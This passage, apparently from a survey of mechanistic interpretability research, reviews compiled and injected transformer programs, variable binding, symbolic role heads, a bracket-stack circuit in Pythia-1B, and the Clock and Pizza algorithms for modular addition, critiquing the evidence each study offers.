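Compiled models are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each feature lines up with a coordinate, so even a method that only inspects single coordinates would do well. Making compiled models more realistic can destroy the exact labelling that makes them useful. When Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled sorting program, it still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The compressed model seemed to store each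 token's target position as a single number, while the original used a separate dimension for every possible position, so the compiler's labels no longer described the model exactly.

### Tracr-Injection

Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, tried to put compiled programs into a pretrained language model, GPT-2 Large. They gave the compiled model and GPT-2 the same inputs and trained GPT-2 together with a linear map W, so that W would turn GPT-2's residual stream into the compiled model's. The training loss was the sum of three terms with equal weights:

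- L_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss on the correct answer.
- L_ALG = (1/k) · Σ from i = 0 to k of [1 − cos(Wh_i, c_i)] compares the two residual streams. Here h_i is GPT-2's state after layer i, c_i is the compiled model's, and k is the number of compiled layers. Each term is zero when the two vectors point the same way.
- L_KL penalises changes in GPT-2's predictions on ordinary web text, so that it doesn't forget what it knew.

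These losses alone would allow GPT-2 to write the program's variables into the subspace and get its answer from somewhere else. Vergara-Browne and Soto therefore altered the state after layer k during training. If the columns of P span the directions that W reads, the new state is

h′ = PPᵀh + (I − PPᵀ)h_other,

where h_other comes from another example in the same batch. This is a form of retention that fills the rest of the space with real activations instead of a mean, so the later layers cannot get the answer from outside the subspace.

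As with any retention near the end of a computation, though, the later layers may need only the final answer, which the compiled model has already computed by layer k. Earlier layers could compute that answer another way and write the program's variables next to it, because the loss doesn't require that changing an intermediate variable also change the answer.

The three tasks were Shuffle-Dyck, adding two whole numbers, and counting the x's in a string of x's and y's. Shuffle-Dyck requires deciding whether each type of bracket in a string balances separately. Brackets of different types may cross, so "[(])" is correct. The comparison model had ordinary fine-tuning with L_CE and L_KL, without L_ALG or the replacement step.

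| Task | Training inputs | Original GPT-2 | Fine-tuning | Tracr-Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle-Dyck | Up to 30 brackets of three types | 0.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Addition | Numbers up to 450 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 95.0% |
| Counting | Up to 40 letters | 0.0% | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Injection did little damage to the model's other abilities. Its perplexity on Shakespeare, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, was 569.7 before injection and rose by at most 2.7.

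To decode a variable, Vergara-Browne and Soto apply W to the residual stream at a token and take the largest of the coordinates reserved for that variable's values. For "[(])", this recovers the running counts on which the program relies:

| Decoded variable | [ | ( | ] | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square brackets opened minus closed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Round brackets opened minus closed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
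| Balanced so far | No | No | No | Yes |

They then tested whether the model uses the subspace by adding noise to the residual stream at the last layer they had aligned with the program. Noise in the program's directions lowered accuracy considerably more than noise in the same number of random directions. They describe the program's directions in this test as the ones that encode the answer, so the result is good evidence that the model uses the encoded answer, but much weaker evidence that it uses the bracket counts to reach it. Swapping one count for another would have tested the counts directly.

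### The same program on unfamiliar inputs

Vergara-Browne and Soto gave both trained models inputs unlike those in training. The compiled program would solve some of these inputs perfectly, but others exceed the limits it was compiled with.

| Test | Compiled program solves it | Tracr-Injection | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle-Dyck: last bracket missing | Yes | 96.6% | 75.28% |
| Shuffle-Dyck: up to three times as long | No | 98.5% | 88.6% |
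| Shuffle-Dyck: a fourth bracket type | No | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Addition: repeated carries, as in 299 + 1 | Yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Addition: four-digit numbers | No | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Addition: decimals | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Counting: only x's | Yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting: up to three times as long | No | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Counting: every y replaced with z | Yes | 4.6% | 3.0% |

If GPT-2 were running the planted programs, it would score close to 100% in all four rows marked "Yes", but it does so only on brackets. The last row is the clearest failure. The counting program ignores every letter except x, so replacing y with z cannot change its count. The injected model's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 4.6% when this was done, so the model was depending on the y's.

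The failure on four-digit sums leaves open whether the model follows the compiled program, which handles at most three digits and would fail on them too. The results on these sums do show that fine-tuning generalised slightly better. The same reasoning applies to two of the three improvements on brackets. The program doesn't support the longer strings or the fourth bracket type, so a model that copied it exactly would have no reason to do well on them. Injection may have encouraged a more general way of counting brackets.

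The remaining improvement, from 75.28% to 96.6%, is on a test the program does solve. But every string in that test is unbalanced, so a model that always answered "no" would get 100%. The injected model doesn't do that, since it scores 99.9% on the ordinary test, where the answers are evenly split. It could still be biased towards "no" in close cases, and testing it on a matching set of balanced strings would show whether it is.

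W could decode variables from a subspace that affected the model's answers, but the program's rule still failed on new inputs. This can happen because the training only required GPT-2's states to match the program's on training inputs, and many other computations would match there but differ elsewhere. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that GPT-2 probably stops representing the same variables on very unfamiliar inputs. It may instead still represent them, with the later layers using them incorrectly. Decoding the variables on the inputs where the model fails would help distinguish these explanations.

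It is also unclear why results were so much better for brackets than for counting. Vergara-Browne and Soto suggest that some programs are inherently harder for a transformer to learn, and point to RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023). The experiments used only one model and one random seed, so some of the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

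### Planting the causal relations as well

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead used interventions to train small transformers. They assigned each variable of a program to an attention head or an MLP. They then trained the transformer so that swapping that component's activation between two inputs gave the same output as swapping the variable in the program.

Earlier versions of this training never swapped the unassigned components, so these could do part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues describe a network that computes 3x + 2 and passes every swap of its assigned node, although other nodes also affect the output. Their stricter version also swaps the unassigned components and penalises any change in the answer. They trained each of the 16 main models until it passed both kinds of swap on every validation input. The full collection has 86 models, 85 based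 on Tracr programs and one on a simplified circuit for the IOI task. The models' weights are distributed much like those of ordinarily trained transformers.

The collection can reveal differences between methods that a few hand-analysed circuits could not. Researchers had found two ways of searching for circuits, ACDC and subnetwork probing, about equally good, but ACDC was clearly better on the collection's 16 main models (p ≈ 0.0004). More recently, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 semi-synthetic circuits to test whether language models can explain what each component does.

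InterpBench's ground truth covers only whole heads and MLPs, so it cannot show whether DAS has found the right directions inside one. Gupta and colleagues leave training at the level of subspaces to future work. Tracr-Injection does specify the subspace but, unlike InterpBench, doesn't train the causal relations between the variables.

Planted circuits can also test the scores used to judge explanations. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared the known circuits of ten InterpBench models with altered circuits of the same size. The score measured how closely a circuit's output matched the full model's when everything outside the circuit was replaced. They checked this score against the share of the full model's answers that the circuit reproduced on new prompts. In one model, they replaced the activations outside the circuit with zeros. In 71.7% of comparisons,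 the altered circuit then scored higher than the known one but reproduced fewer of the model's answers, by 61 percentage points on average. When they used activations from other inputs instead of zeros, this happened in 1.1% of comparisons.

This supports the earlier warnings about setting activations to zero, but the comparison somewhat favours replacing them with activations from other inputs. Geng and colleagues also made this kind of replacement when they measured the circuits' answers on new prompts, and the InterpBench models were trained to withstand it.

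### Why success may not carry over

Lindner and colleagues regard compiled models as a minimum bar for a method. Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that a method that fails on their small models will not give faithful results on large ones, but one of their own results makes this doubtful. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection, did poorly on InterpBench. The models' gradients were unusually small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained them to pass every swap. If so, the method did poorly because of how the algorithm was put into the models, and it might work better on an ordinary model.

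Success on these models is also hard to transfer to trained networks, which may solve the task in another way. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight tasks for which they had written RASP programs. Most reached at least 99.5% accuracy, but the attention patterns fully matched the program on only one task. The sorting program needs two layers, yet one-layer transformers learned to sort just as well, apparently by counting how often each symbol occurred and working out the order from the counts, which is possible when the alphabet is small. Testing those transformers for the variables of the two-layer program would have meant testing for the wrong algorithm.

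Some trained networks may have no short program to find. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translated small trained transformers into a variant of RASP, then removed every part it could while keeping at least 90% of the model's predictions. This often produced a short, readable program, such as one that counts brackets, for models that also worked on inputs longer than those in training, but it failed to produce one for models that did not. If every model in a test set contains a planted program, the test cannot show what a method would report about a model with no short program, unless the researchers also give the method wrong programs to look for.

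## Variable binding, stacks and chains of steps

A compiled model comes with a list of its variables, but when a network learns a task from examples, the researcher has to propose the list. Computer programs make a good test case because running them depends on variable binding, which means storing a value under a name and retrieving it by that name, whatever the name and value are. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer to do this and followed it from its first training steps to near-perfect accuracy.

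### Following a chain of assignments

Each program in the study has 16 assignments and a query. A shortened one looks like this:

```
b = 8
q = b
d = 3
z = q
#z:
```

The last line is a query for the value of z. The answer is 8, three assignments away (z = q, q = b, b = 8), and the line d = 3 is a distractor. The real programs contain whole chains of distractors, some of which branch off the queried chain. The answer in these programs is between one and four assignments away. The researchers made sure the programs contained several long chains, since a model could otherwise pick the digit at the end of the longest one.

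At least two explicit algorithms solve this task. One starts at the query and works backwards from z to q to b to 8. The other resolves each assignment as it comes, so z already has the value 8 when the query arrives.

The transformer has 37.8 million parameters, 12 layers with eight attention heads each, and a 512-dimensional residual stream. After training on 450,000 programs, it gave the right answer for over 99.9% of 49,000 new ones. Another model, trained without 10% of the possible name-digit pairs, did about as well, so the model had not simply memorised pairs.

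Training went through three phases, which also appeared in five further runs with other random seeds. For the first 800 steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the model had learned a shortcut of answering with the digit on the first line. This digit is often correct because long chains tend to begin early in a program. The model also learned a weaker version for the second line. In this phase it solved over 90% of the programs with the answer on line 1 and about 65% of those with the answer on line 2. In the last phase, from step 34,000 to 105,400, accuracy rose above 99% for chains of every length, wherever the answer was.

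### Tracing the value through the layers

To find out how the trained model gets the answer, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the root of the queried chain, for example from 8 to 5. They then ran the model on the original program, but replaced the whole state at one token and layer with the corresponding state from a run on the changed program. If the model answered 5, that state carried the value.

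When the answer was not on the first two lines, the value generally moved along the right-hand sides of the chain. In the example, it would start at the 8 in b = 8, move to the b in q = b and then to the q in z = q, and finally reach the query. Patching single attention heads showed that heads in layers 6 and 7 made the first move, heads in layers 7 to 9 made the next two, and three heads in layer 11 brought the value to the output position. One head in layer 8 took part in both the second and the third move, which suggests that the value is encoded similarly at different positions in the chain.

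This favours the second algorithm. No token receives information from later ones, so the model's computation at q = b cannot depend on the later query for z. The model still brings the value to that line, and presumably does the same on the distractor lines.

But the model also kept its first-line shortcut, although the second-line shortcut faded. In programs with the answer on line 1 and a chain of two or more assignments, layer 1 moved the number directly to the final colon, bypassing the chain. Throughout the rest of training, replacing the colon's state at layer 2 changed the answer in over 80% of programs with the answer on line 1.

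The model is almost always right on ordinary test programs, so the shortcut goes unnoticed until the program's length changes. When the answer was on line 2 or later, the model did well on programs of very different lengths, up to 25 lines. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The description "the model dereferences variables" is therefore accurate for some inputs and wrong for others, even when the model answers both correctly.

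The account has a bigger gap for chains of four assignments, where patching could not trace the value at all past the second right-hand side, although the model still answered correctly. One possible reason is that the value reaches the answer by several routes, and replacing one state at a time leaves the others intact. The model also solved chains of up to 13 assignments when the answer was not on the first lines. The route that patching revealed starts only in layer 6 and uses about one layer per move, so a 12-layer model cannot follow 13 assignments that way. The model must use some other method on long chains, which patching did not identify.

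### What the subspace swaps say about memory

Wu and colleagues next tested whether digits and names have their own subspaces. They took the residual stream at the right-hand-side tokens, excluding programs that the first-line shortcut solves, and reduced its 512 dimensions to 256 principal components. They then trained one linear classifier on these components to predict the digit on the right of the line and another to predict the variable name on the left. A penalty on the size of the weights pushed most of them to zero. This left 10 components for digits and 26 for names, matching the numbers of digits and letters in the task.

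They then swapped only these components between programs that differed in a digit or a name. The swap succeeded in 92.17% of cases for digits and 87.08% for names, which is high for subspaces with 2% and 5% of the dimensions. A random subspace of the same size would hold little of the state, but other sets of principal components might hold a good deal, and the paper gives no success rate for swapping them. It also gives none for swapping the whole state at the same places, so it is hard to tell whether some swaps failed because the subspaces miss part of the variable or because the model can also get it from elsewhere.

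From these experiments, Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses its residual stream as an "addressable memory". In a computer, such a memory has contents, addresses, and a procedure for looking up the contents by address. The digit swaps test the contents and the name swaps test the addresses, but neither tests the lookup procedure. Testing it would require showing that an attention head looking up b compares its query with the keys of earlier lines along the 26 name components. The head patching shows that certain heads move the value, but not what determines which line they read from.

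The order of the steps also rests on whole-state patching at successive layers. The researchers examined the two subspaces in the state that enters layer 6, before the heads identified by the patching first move a value, so the subspaces describe a line as the model has just read it. This doesn't show whether the same 10 components still hold the 8 after it has moved to q = b. The shared head in layer 8 is only indirect evidence that they do.

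A model could instead keep a table of all variables and update it after every line. The researchers looked for such a table with linear probes at the ends of lines. At the best layer, the probes gave the right value for only 30.87% of the variables assigned so far and the complete table in 8.90% of cases. The researchers suggest that the model tracks only the bindings it needs, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since on the earlier lines the model cannot yet determine which bindings it will need. More likely, each binding stays on its own line until it is read, which is closer to a memory than to a table.

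### Identifiers and order in pretrained models

In these programs, a variable's name appears again in the query, so a model can search for it. Ordinary text poses a similar problem: "Ann lives in Rome. Bob lives in Oslo. Where does Bob live?" The model has to connect Bob with Oslo even though the text mentions both cities. Feng and Steinhardt found in *How do language models bind entities in context?* (2024) that language models add one identifier vector to both Ann and Rome and another to both Bob and Oslo. To answer, the model looks up Bob's identifier and retrieves the city that shares it.

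The identifier only marks which items belong together and is not itself a name or a value, much like the role vectors in Smolensky's tensor products. Wu and colleagues, in a review of this work, report that Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of two families, Pythia and LLaMA, and could transplant identifiers from one task to another. The transplants are the more telling result because they would have failed if the identifiers had been tied to particular names or cities.

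*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai and colleagues, 2024) described this code more closely. According to Wu and colleagues, it reported a low-rank subspace that encodes the order in which entities appear, and editing that subspace changed which attribute the model assigned to each entity. In the example, Bob and Oslo would both carry the code for "second". Changing Bob's code to "first" should make the model answer Rome. The code is distinct from position in the text, which would change if someone inserted a few words before Ann.

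Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that retrieving entities by their order becomes unreliable when a text binds many of them, especially for those in the middle. Models then also find an entity through the content of its partner or through a direct pointer to the entity itself. A researcher who tests only the order hypothesis would see its score fall on long lists and might wrongly conclude that the model has no order code.

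A model can also represent a binding correctly and still answer wrongly. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built probes that read out facts such as who has which job, using a binding subspace in which tokens that belong together are similar. According to Wu and colleagues, the probes remained fairly accurate when a bias or an adversarial attack made the model's own answers unfaithful to the text. In such cases, something between the binding and the output overrides the binding.

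### A test for region labels

Smolensky and colleagues' compiled transformer has a variable that labels every symbol with the region of the prompt it belongs to. They consider Feng and Steinhardt's identifiers a direct counterpart of this variable. In their example, the prompt contains the question B C V D E, its answer D E V B C, and then a new question, F G V J K L. The strings on either side of V change places, so the correct continuation is J K L V F G.

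To begin this continuation, the compiled program first determines from the example's answer that the string from the right of V comes first. It then has to fetch that string, but the prompt contains two with the same role in the template, D E from the example and J K L from the new question. Only the region label distinguishes them, so the program uses it to select J K L.

If trained transformers work similarly, the residual stream should have a subspace in which all symbols of one region have the same projection. Smolensky and colleagues propose this as a test but have not run it. If the regions are not known in advance, they suggest searching for a division of the prompt that produces such shared projections.

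Equal projections alone would be weak evidence. A direction along which no symbol varies also passes the test, and neighbouring symbols resemble each other anyway because their positions are similar. The projection should also differ between regions and stay the same when a region becomes longer or moves. An interchange would be even stronger evidence. If the experimenter swapped the region labels of the two questions and changed nothing else, the compiled program would begin its answer with D instead of J. A trained model that uses such labels should make the same mistake.

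### Heads that respond to roles

Some evidence that pretrained models process abstract roles comes from attention heads. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B two short sequences that followed the same rule and asked it to complete a third. The rule was either ABA, as in "cat dog cat", or ABB, as in "cat dog dog". The words were random, so the model could not rely on familiar associations, and it was right 95% of the time.

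They propose that it works in three stages:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the third word of each example with the first two and give it the role A or B.
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* at the end of the prompt read these roles and predict the role that comes next.
3. In late layers, *retrieval heads* find the word in the unfinished sequence that has this role and copy it.

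To separate roles from words, Yang and colleagues compared prompts such as "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat". Both end in "cat", but the word has role A in the first and role B in the second. They patched activations at this word, so a change in the model's answer could not come from the word itself. Patching pushed the answer towards the other rule in early layers at the third words, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. A second patch kept the rule but swapped the two words of the unfinished sequence. Its effect appeared in later layers, again at the end of the prompt. The locations and their order fit the three stages.

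The attention patterns largely fit too, and ablation showed that the model depends on these heads. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any type quickly drove the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers instead removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the model's heads to get the same effect.

The outputs of the first two types of head were similar mainly when the role was the same, but they also kept some information about the particular words. Because the heads were not perfectly abstract, Yang and colleagues think the model carries out an approximate version of their algorithm. They patched and removed whole head outputs, so the results do not show which directions of the residual stream carry the roles.

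The task creates a further ambiguity because, with only two rules, "the third word has role A" and "the rule is ABA" are always true together. A head that encodes the rule as a whole would pass the same tests as one that assigns a role to a word. The symbolic induction heads overlap strongly with heads that produce *function vectors*, which are summaries of the task a prompt demonstrates (the correlation between the two scores is 0.82). They hardly overlap with ordinary induction heads, which match the current token to an earlier occurrence and copy what followed it (0.13). Yang and colleagues read the first correlation as a sign that function vectors can support symbolic computation. It is also consistent with these heads mainly passing later layers information about which of two tasks to perform. Longer patterns with more symbols could separate the two readings, because different rules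 can then give the same role to the same word.

### The same signature without attention

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on a version of this task with one example instead of two. Their transformers developed symbol abstraction heads in the first layer but neither of the other two types. The rest of the computation seemed to happen within the residual stream at the final position. In early layers, the two query tokens occupied separate subspaces there, determined by their roles. Later layers appeared to rotate these subspaces, depending on the rule, until the correct token was where the output is read.

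Results from linear decoders support part of this account. In an ABA prompt, the answer is the A token. At layers 0 to 4, a decoder trained on such prompts also picked the A token on ABB prompts, where B is correct. At layers 7 to 11, it picked the correct answer under both rules. The state thus changes from encoding roles to encoding the answer. A rotation would produce this change, but so would later layers that write the answer into a new subspace and leave the old one unused.

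For a causal test, Li and Webb averaged the residual stream at the example's third token over many ABA prompts (e_A) and over matching ABB prompts (e_B). On a new ABA prompt, they replaced the state z at that token with

z − e_A + e_B

in every layer at once, and counted how often the model gave the answer for ABB. They call this share the *flip rate*. It is a test of abstraction because the averages come from other tokens than the ones in the new prompt.

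More varied training data raised the flip rate, from near 0% with 200 different examples to 100% with 100,000 or more. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules, the model generalised to new prompts, but its flip rate was only 5% when it first reached high accuracy. Using ten rules raised this to 95%, and training much longer on two rules also increased it sharply. In another experiment, each token appeared only in role A or only in role B during training. The models still did well on prompts that kept tokens in their usual roles, but the flip rate fell from 98% to almost zero. Small-vocabulary models trained this way failed when the roles were reversed, as one would expect if they had learned which token goes where. High accuracy on new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model has an abstract code.

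More surprisingly, attention was unnecessary. Li and Webb trained a plain multi-layer perceptron that receives all tokens at once, and it reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. They also tested a binding task, in which a model reads two pairs such as "Alice friendly Bob tall" and has to give the attribute of one person. Both the transformer and the perceptron had a flip rate of 100% for the identifiers that link a person to an attribute.

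Li and Webb conclude that varied data matters more than architecture for the development of symbolic mechanisms. Their result also means that a network can have a flip rate of 100% without following the three-stage algorithm, since the perceptron has no heads that could carry out the stages. Such a flip rate shows only that the network has a code for the rule that works across tokens, and that its answer depends on this code. How the perceptron uses the code is still unknown.

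### Working backwards, one layer at a time

In the assignment programs, every line can use what came before it. A model has to work differently when the facts come in random order and the goal comes last. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) studied a small transformer trained on this kind of problem. It received the edges of a tree in random order, followed by a goal leaf, and had to write out the path from the root to that leaf.

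The model began at the leaf. One layer found the leaf's parent and copied it to the current position, the next layer found the parent of that node, and so on towards the root. Each step of this algorithm, called backward chaining, corresponds to one layer, so a researcher can predict which node should be present after each layer.

The number of layers limits how far it can follow a path. For longer paths, the model worked on several sections of the path in parallel at other token positions and then joined them. Something similar could explain how the dereferencing model handles 13 assignments, but nobody has tested this.

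### A stack in Pythia-1B

Nested brackets require another kind of memory, because the model needs to return to an earlier item after dealing with later ones. The standard algorithm uses a stack. It puts each opening bracket on top, removes the top one when its partner arrives, and closes whatever is on top next:

| Token read | Stack afterwards | Closing bracket that fits next |
|---|---|---|
| ( | ( | ) |
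| [ | ( [ | ] |
| ] | ( | ) |
| { | ( { | } |

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, looked for this algorithm in the language model Pythia-1B. Their main purpose was to compare each component's causal role with the shape of the loss around its weights, so they needed a circuit they had identified by interventions. The model had learned from ordinary text and code, not from bracket exercises. On strings with four bracket types and up to 16 levels of nesting, it predicted the right closing bracket at about 60% of the positions where one came next. In most errors it predicted an opening bracket, which is often legal too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

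The researchers assigned roles to 26 attention heads and MLPs. Early ones encode the current token and update the stack, later ones read the required type and convert it into a closing bracket, and the last MLPs adjust the prediction. They then fitted the part of the residual stream that depends on the stack. If slot i contains a bracket of type σ(i) and d slots are full, the fit is

ĥ = b + Σ from i = 1 to d of (o_i + e_(i,σ(i))).

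Here b is a constant vector, o_i represents slot i being occupied, and e_(i,σ(i)) represents the type it contains. The four type vectors of a slot add up to zero, so they span three dimensions, and occupancy adds a fourth. With six slots, the stack subspace has 24 dimensions. The answer subspace is the three-dimensional span of the model's output weights for the four closing brackets, after subtracting their average.

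Ji and colleagues removed each subspace from the outputs of the components that write to it. They did this on strings they had not used for fitting, and repeated it with five random subspaces of the same size:

| Removed | From | Accuracy | With random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 61.4% | |
| Stack (24 dimensions) | 5 MLPs, 3 heads | 14.8% | 58.4–62.6% |
| Answer (3 dimensions) | 4 MLPs, 11 heads | 39.3% | 60.4–61.8% |

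The stack directions clearly affect accuracy, even though the fit accounts for only 8% to 13% of the activation variance in the layers tested. The effect varies by layer. Removing the stack subspace from the layer 3 MLP alone lowered accuracy by 18.7 percentage points, while removing it from the layer 2 MLP did not lower accuracy at all. Removing the answer subspace from any one of the last three MLPs raised accuracy slightly, so these MLPs normally make the model less likely to choose the correct closing bracket.

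The opposite test gave weaker support. When the researchers kept only the directions for token, stack, position and answer in 24 components, the model retained 76.3% of its preference for the right closing bracket over a wrong one. It retained 90.3% when they instead kept the main principal components, 128 for each MLP and 64 for each head. This second set had more directions in some of the 24 components, but it required no hypothesis about stacks. This result therefore gives little reason to prefer the named variables over a generic summary of the activity.

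Linear probes could only partly recover the stack's contents. At layer 5, a probe identified the bracket type in the bottom slot 79.4% of the time, and accuracy fell to 50.0% by the fourth slot. Removing the stack subspace from the early MLPs lowered these figures by 20 to 34 points, compared with at most about two for a random subspace. A real stack would hold every type exactly. The errors may occur because Pythia is imperfect at the task, or because it encodes the types in a way that a linear probe cannot fully read. Probes for nesting depth also need an untrained model as a control, because one such probe, on strings with two bracket types, reached an R² of 0.864 before the model was trained.

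The roles of individual heads also changed during training. In strings with two bracket types, one head in layer 7 contributed at first, another was important by step 3,000, and a third still contributed at the end. By step 32,000, removing either of the first two improved the result. In the dereferencing model, by contrast, the early first-line route remained and the later mechanism developed around it.

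Removal shows that the model needs something in the 24 dimensions, but not that it pushes and pops. A rival algorithm without a stack could, when a closing bracket is due, search the earlier tokens for the most recent unmatched opening bracket and read its type. Parts of Pythia seem to work like this. Ji and colleagues found a head in layer 14 that attends to the matching opening bracket, and its attention there fell by about two thirds when they replaced that token's key with the key of a different bracket type. The head is imprecise, though, and attended most strongly to the matching bracket in only 17.57% of cases. Such a search also requires information about which brackets are still open, so removing the stack directions would damage it as well.

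An interchange could help decide between the two. Suppose the model has read "( [" and the experimenter changes the type in the bottom slot from round to curly at the last token, leaving the earlier token unchanged. The model should still close the square bracket first. It should then write a closing curly bracket if it carries its stack forward, or a closing round bracket if it goes back to the original opening bracket.

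## Addition and circular number codes

For brackets and assignments, researchers began with algorithms that a programmer might write. In the best-understood work on addition, researchers instead began with the weights of a small trained transformer and worked out from them an algorithm based on rotation. Large language models also encode some quantities on circles, but this doesn't by itself show that they add by rotation too.

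### Adding by rotation

Adding modulo p means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock. The numbers from 0 to p − 1 fit on a circle. Choose a whole number k, set w = 2πk/p, and give each number a the point

(cos wa, sin wa).

Each step from a to a + 1 turns the point by the angle w, and after p steps it is back where it started. Adding b therefore means turning by wb. A network can do this with products of coordinates, because of the angle-sum identities:

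cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

With k = 1, each step modulo 12 is 30°, so 8 is at 240°, or (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, or (−1, 0). For 8 + 6, the identities give a cosine of (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and a sine of (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, the position of 2.

To choose an answer, the network can give every candidate c the score

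cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc,

which is a weighted sum of the two coordinates it has just computed. The right answer scores 1. In the example, though, the neighbours 1 and 3 still score 0.87, and the gap shrinks as p grows. Adding the scores for several values of k widens it. With p = 113, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the next number about −2.

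### Ten directions in a trained network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found those five frequencies in a one-layer transformer they trained to add modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*). They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network's embeddings, its vectors for the input numbers, consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at six frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of them.

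The MLP's 512 neurons affect the 113 output scores through one matrix, the product of the MLP's output weights and the final readout. Nanda and colleagues found that this matrix reads almost nothing except ten directions in the space of neuron activations, one for the sine and one for the cosine at each frequency. They projected the activations onto these directions, then removed them instead:

| MLP activations | Loss |
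|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Only the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Everything except the ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing uniformly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so the network did worse than chance without the ten directions. But this contrast is weaker evidence for the algorithm than it looks, because the ten directions came from the output matrix, and the part of that matrix outside them has less than 0.55% of its norm. The output depends almost entirely on these directions, so removing them would almost certainly damage the answer and keeping only them would hardly affect it, whatever the network had stored there.

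The activations along these directions are more informative. If the network follows the identities, each projection should vary with the inputs as cos w(a + b) or sin w(a + b). These functions explained 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance. Nanda and colleagues also found that, for 433 of the 512 neurons, squares and products of sines and cosines of the inputs at a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance. Replacing those neurons with the fitted formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

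The researchers also used this account to follow training. The network first memorised its training pairs and began to answer new ones correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as *grokking*. From pass 1,400 onwards, however, removing the five frequencies from the output increasingly hurt performance on the training pairs. The network was therefore already building the rotation mechanism before its test accuracy improved. The improvement came suddenly, as the network lost the memorised answers.

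### The Clock and the Pizza

This algorithm later became known as the Clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a network can have very similar circular embeddings but compute the answer differently. Their example was a transformer whose attention gives both input numbers the same fixed weight. Such attention can only average the two points, so it can't compute the products of their coordinates that the Clock needs.

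The average follows from two more identities, cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) cos((x + y)/2) and sin x + sin y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) sin((x + y)/2). With x = wa and y = wb, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

Its direction depends on the sum, at half the angle. Its distance from the centre depends on the difference a − b, which has no bearing on the answer. Here are three pairs that all add up to 2 modulo 12:

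| Pair | a − b | cos(w(a − b)/2) | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 6 | 2 | 0.87 | (−0.75, −0.43) |
| 11 and 3 | 8 | −0.5 | (0.43, 0.25) |
| 10 and 4 | 6 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The first two midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides. Each sum has its own line, and together the lines cut the disc like a pizza. To score a candidate c, the network can measure how far the midpoint extends along the line for c and subtract how far it extends across it. Taking absolute values makes the side irrelevant, and an MLP can compute an absolute value from two neurons. The score is

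|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · (|cos(w(a + b − c)/2)| − |sin(w(a + b − c)/2)|).

The part in brackets peaks at the right answer and roughly follows the Clock's score, cos w(a + b − c). The factor in front, which the Clock's score doesn't have, is zero for 10 and 4, so this frequency provides no information about their sum. If p is odd, two numbers are never exactly opposite, but they can be nearly so. For such a pair, the network has to rely on other frequencies, at which the two numbers are usually not close to opposite.

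A plot of the embeddings would not reveal which algorithm a network uses. Swapping the circular code for *a* between two inputs would not reveal it either, because both algorithms predict the same answer. Zhong and colleagues therefore used measurements for which the two algorithms predict different results. One of these, *distance irrelevance*, is the fraction of the variation in the correct answer's score that remains among pairs with the same *a* − *b*. It is near 0 for a Pizza, where the difference largely determines the score, and near 1 if the difference explains nothing.

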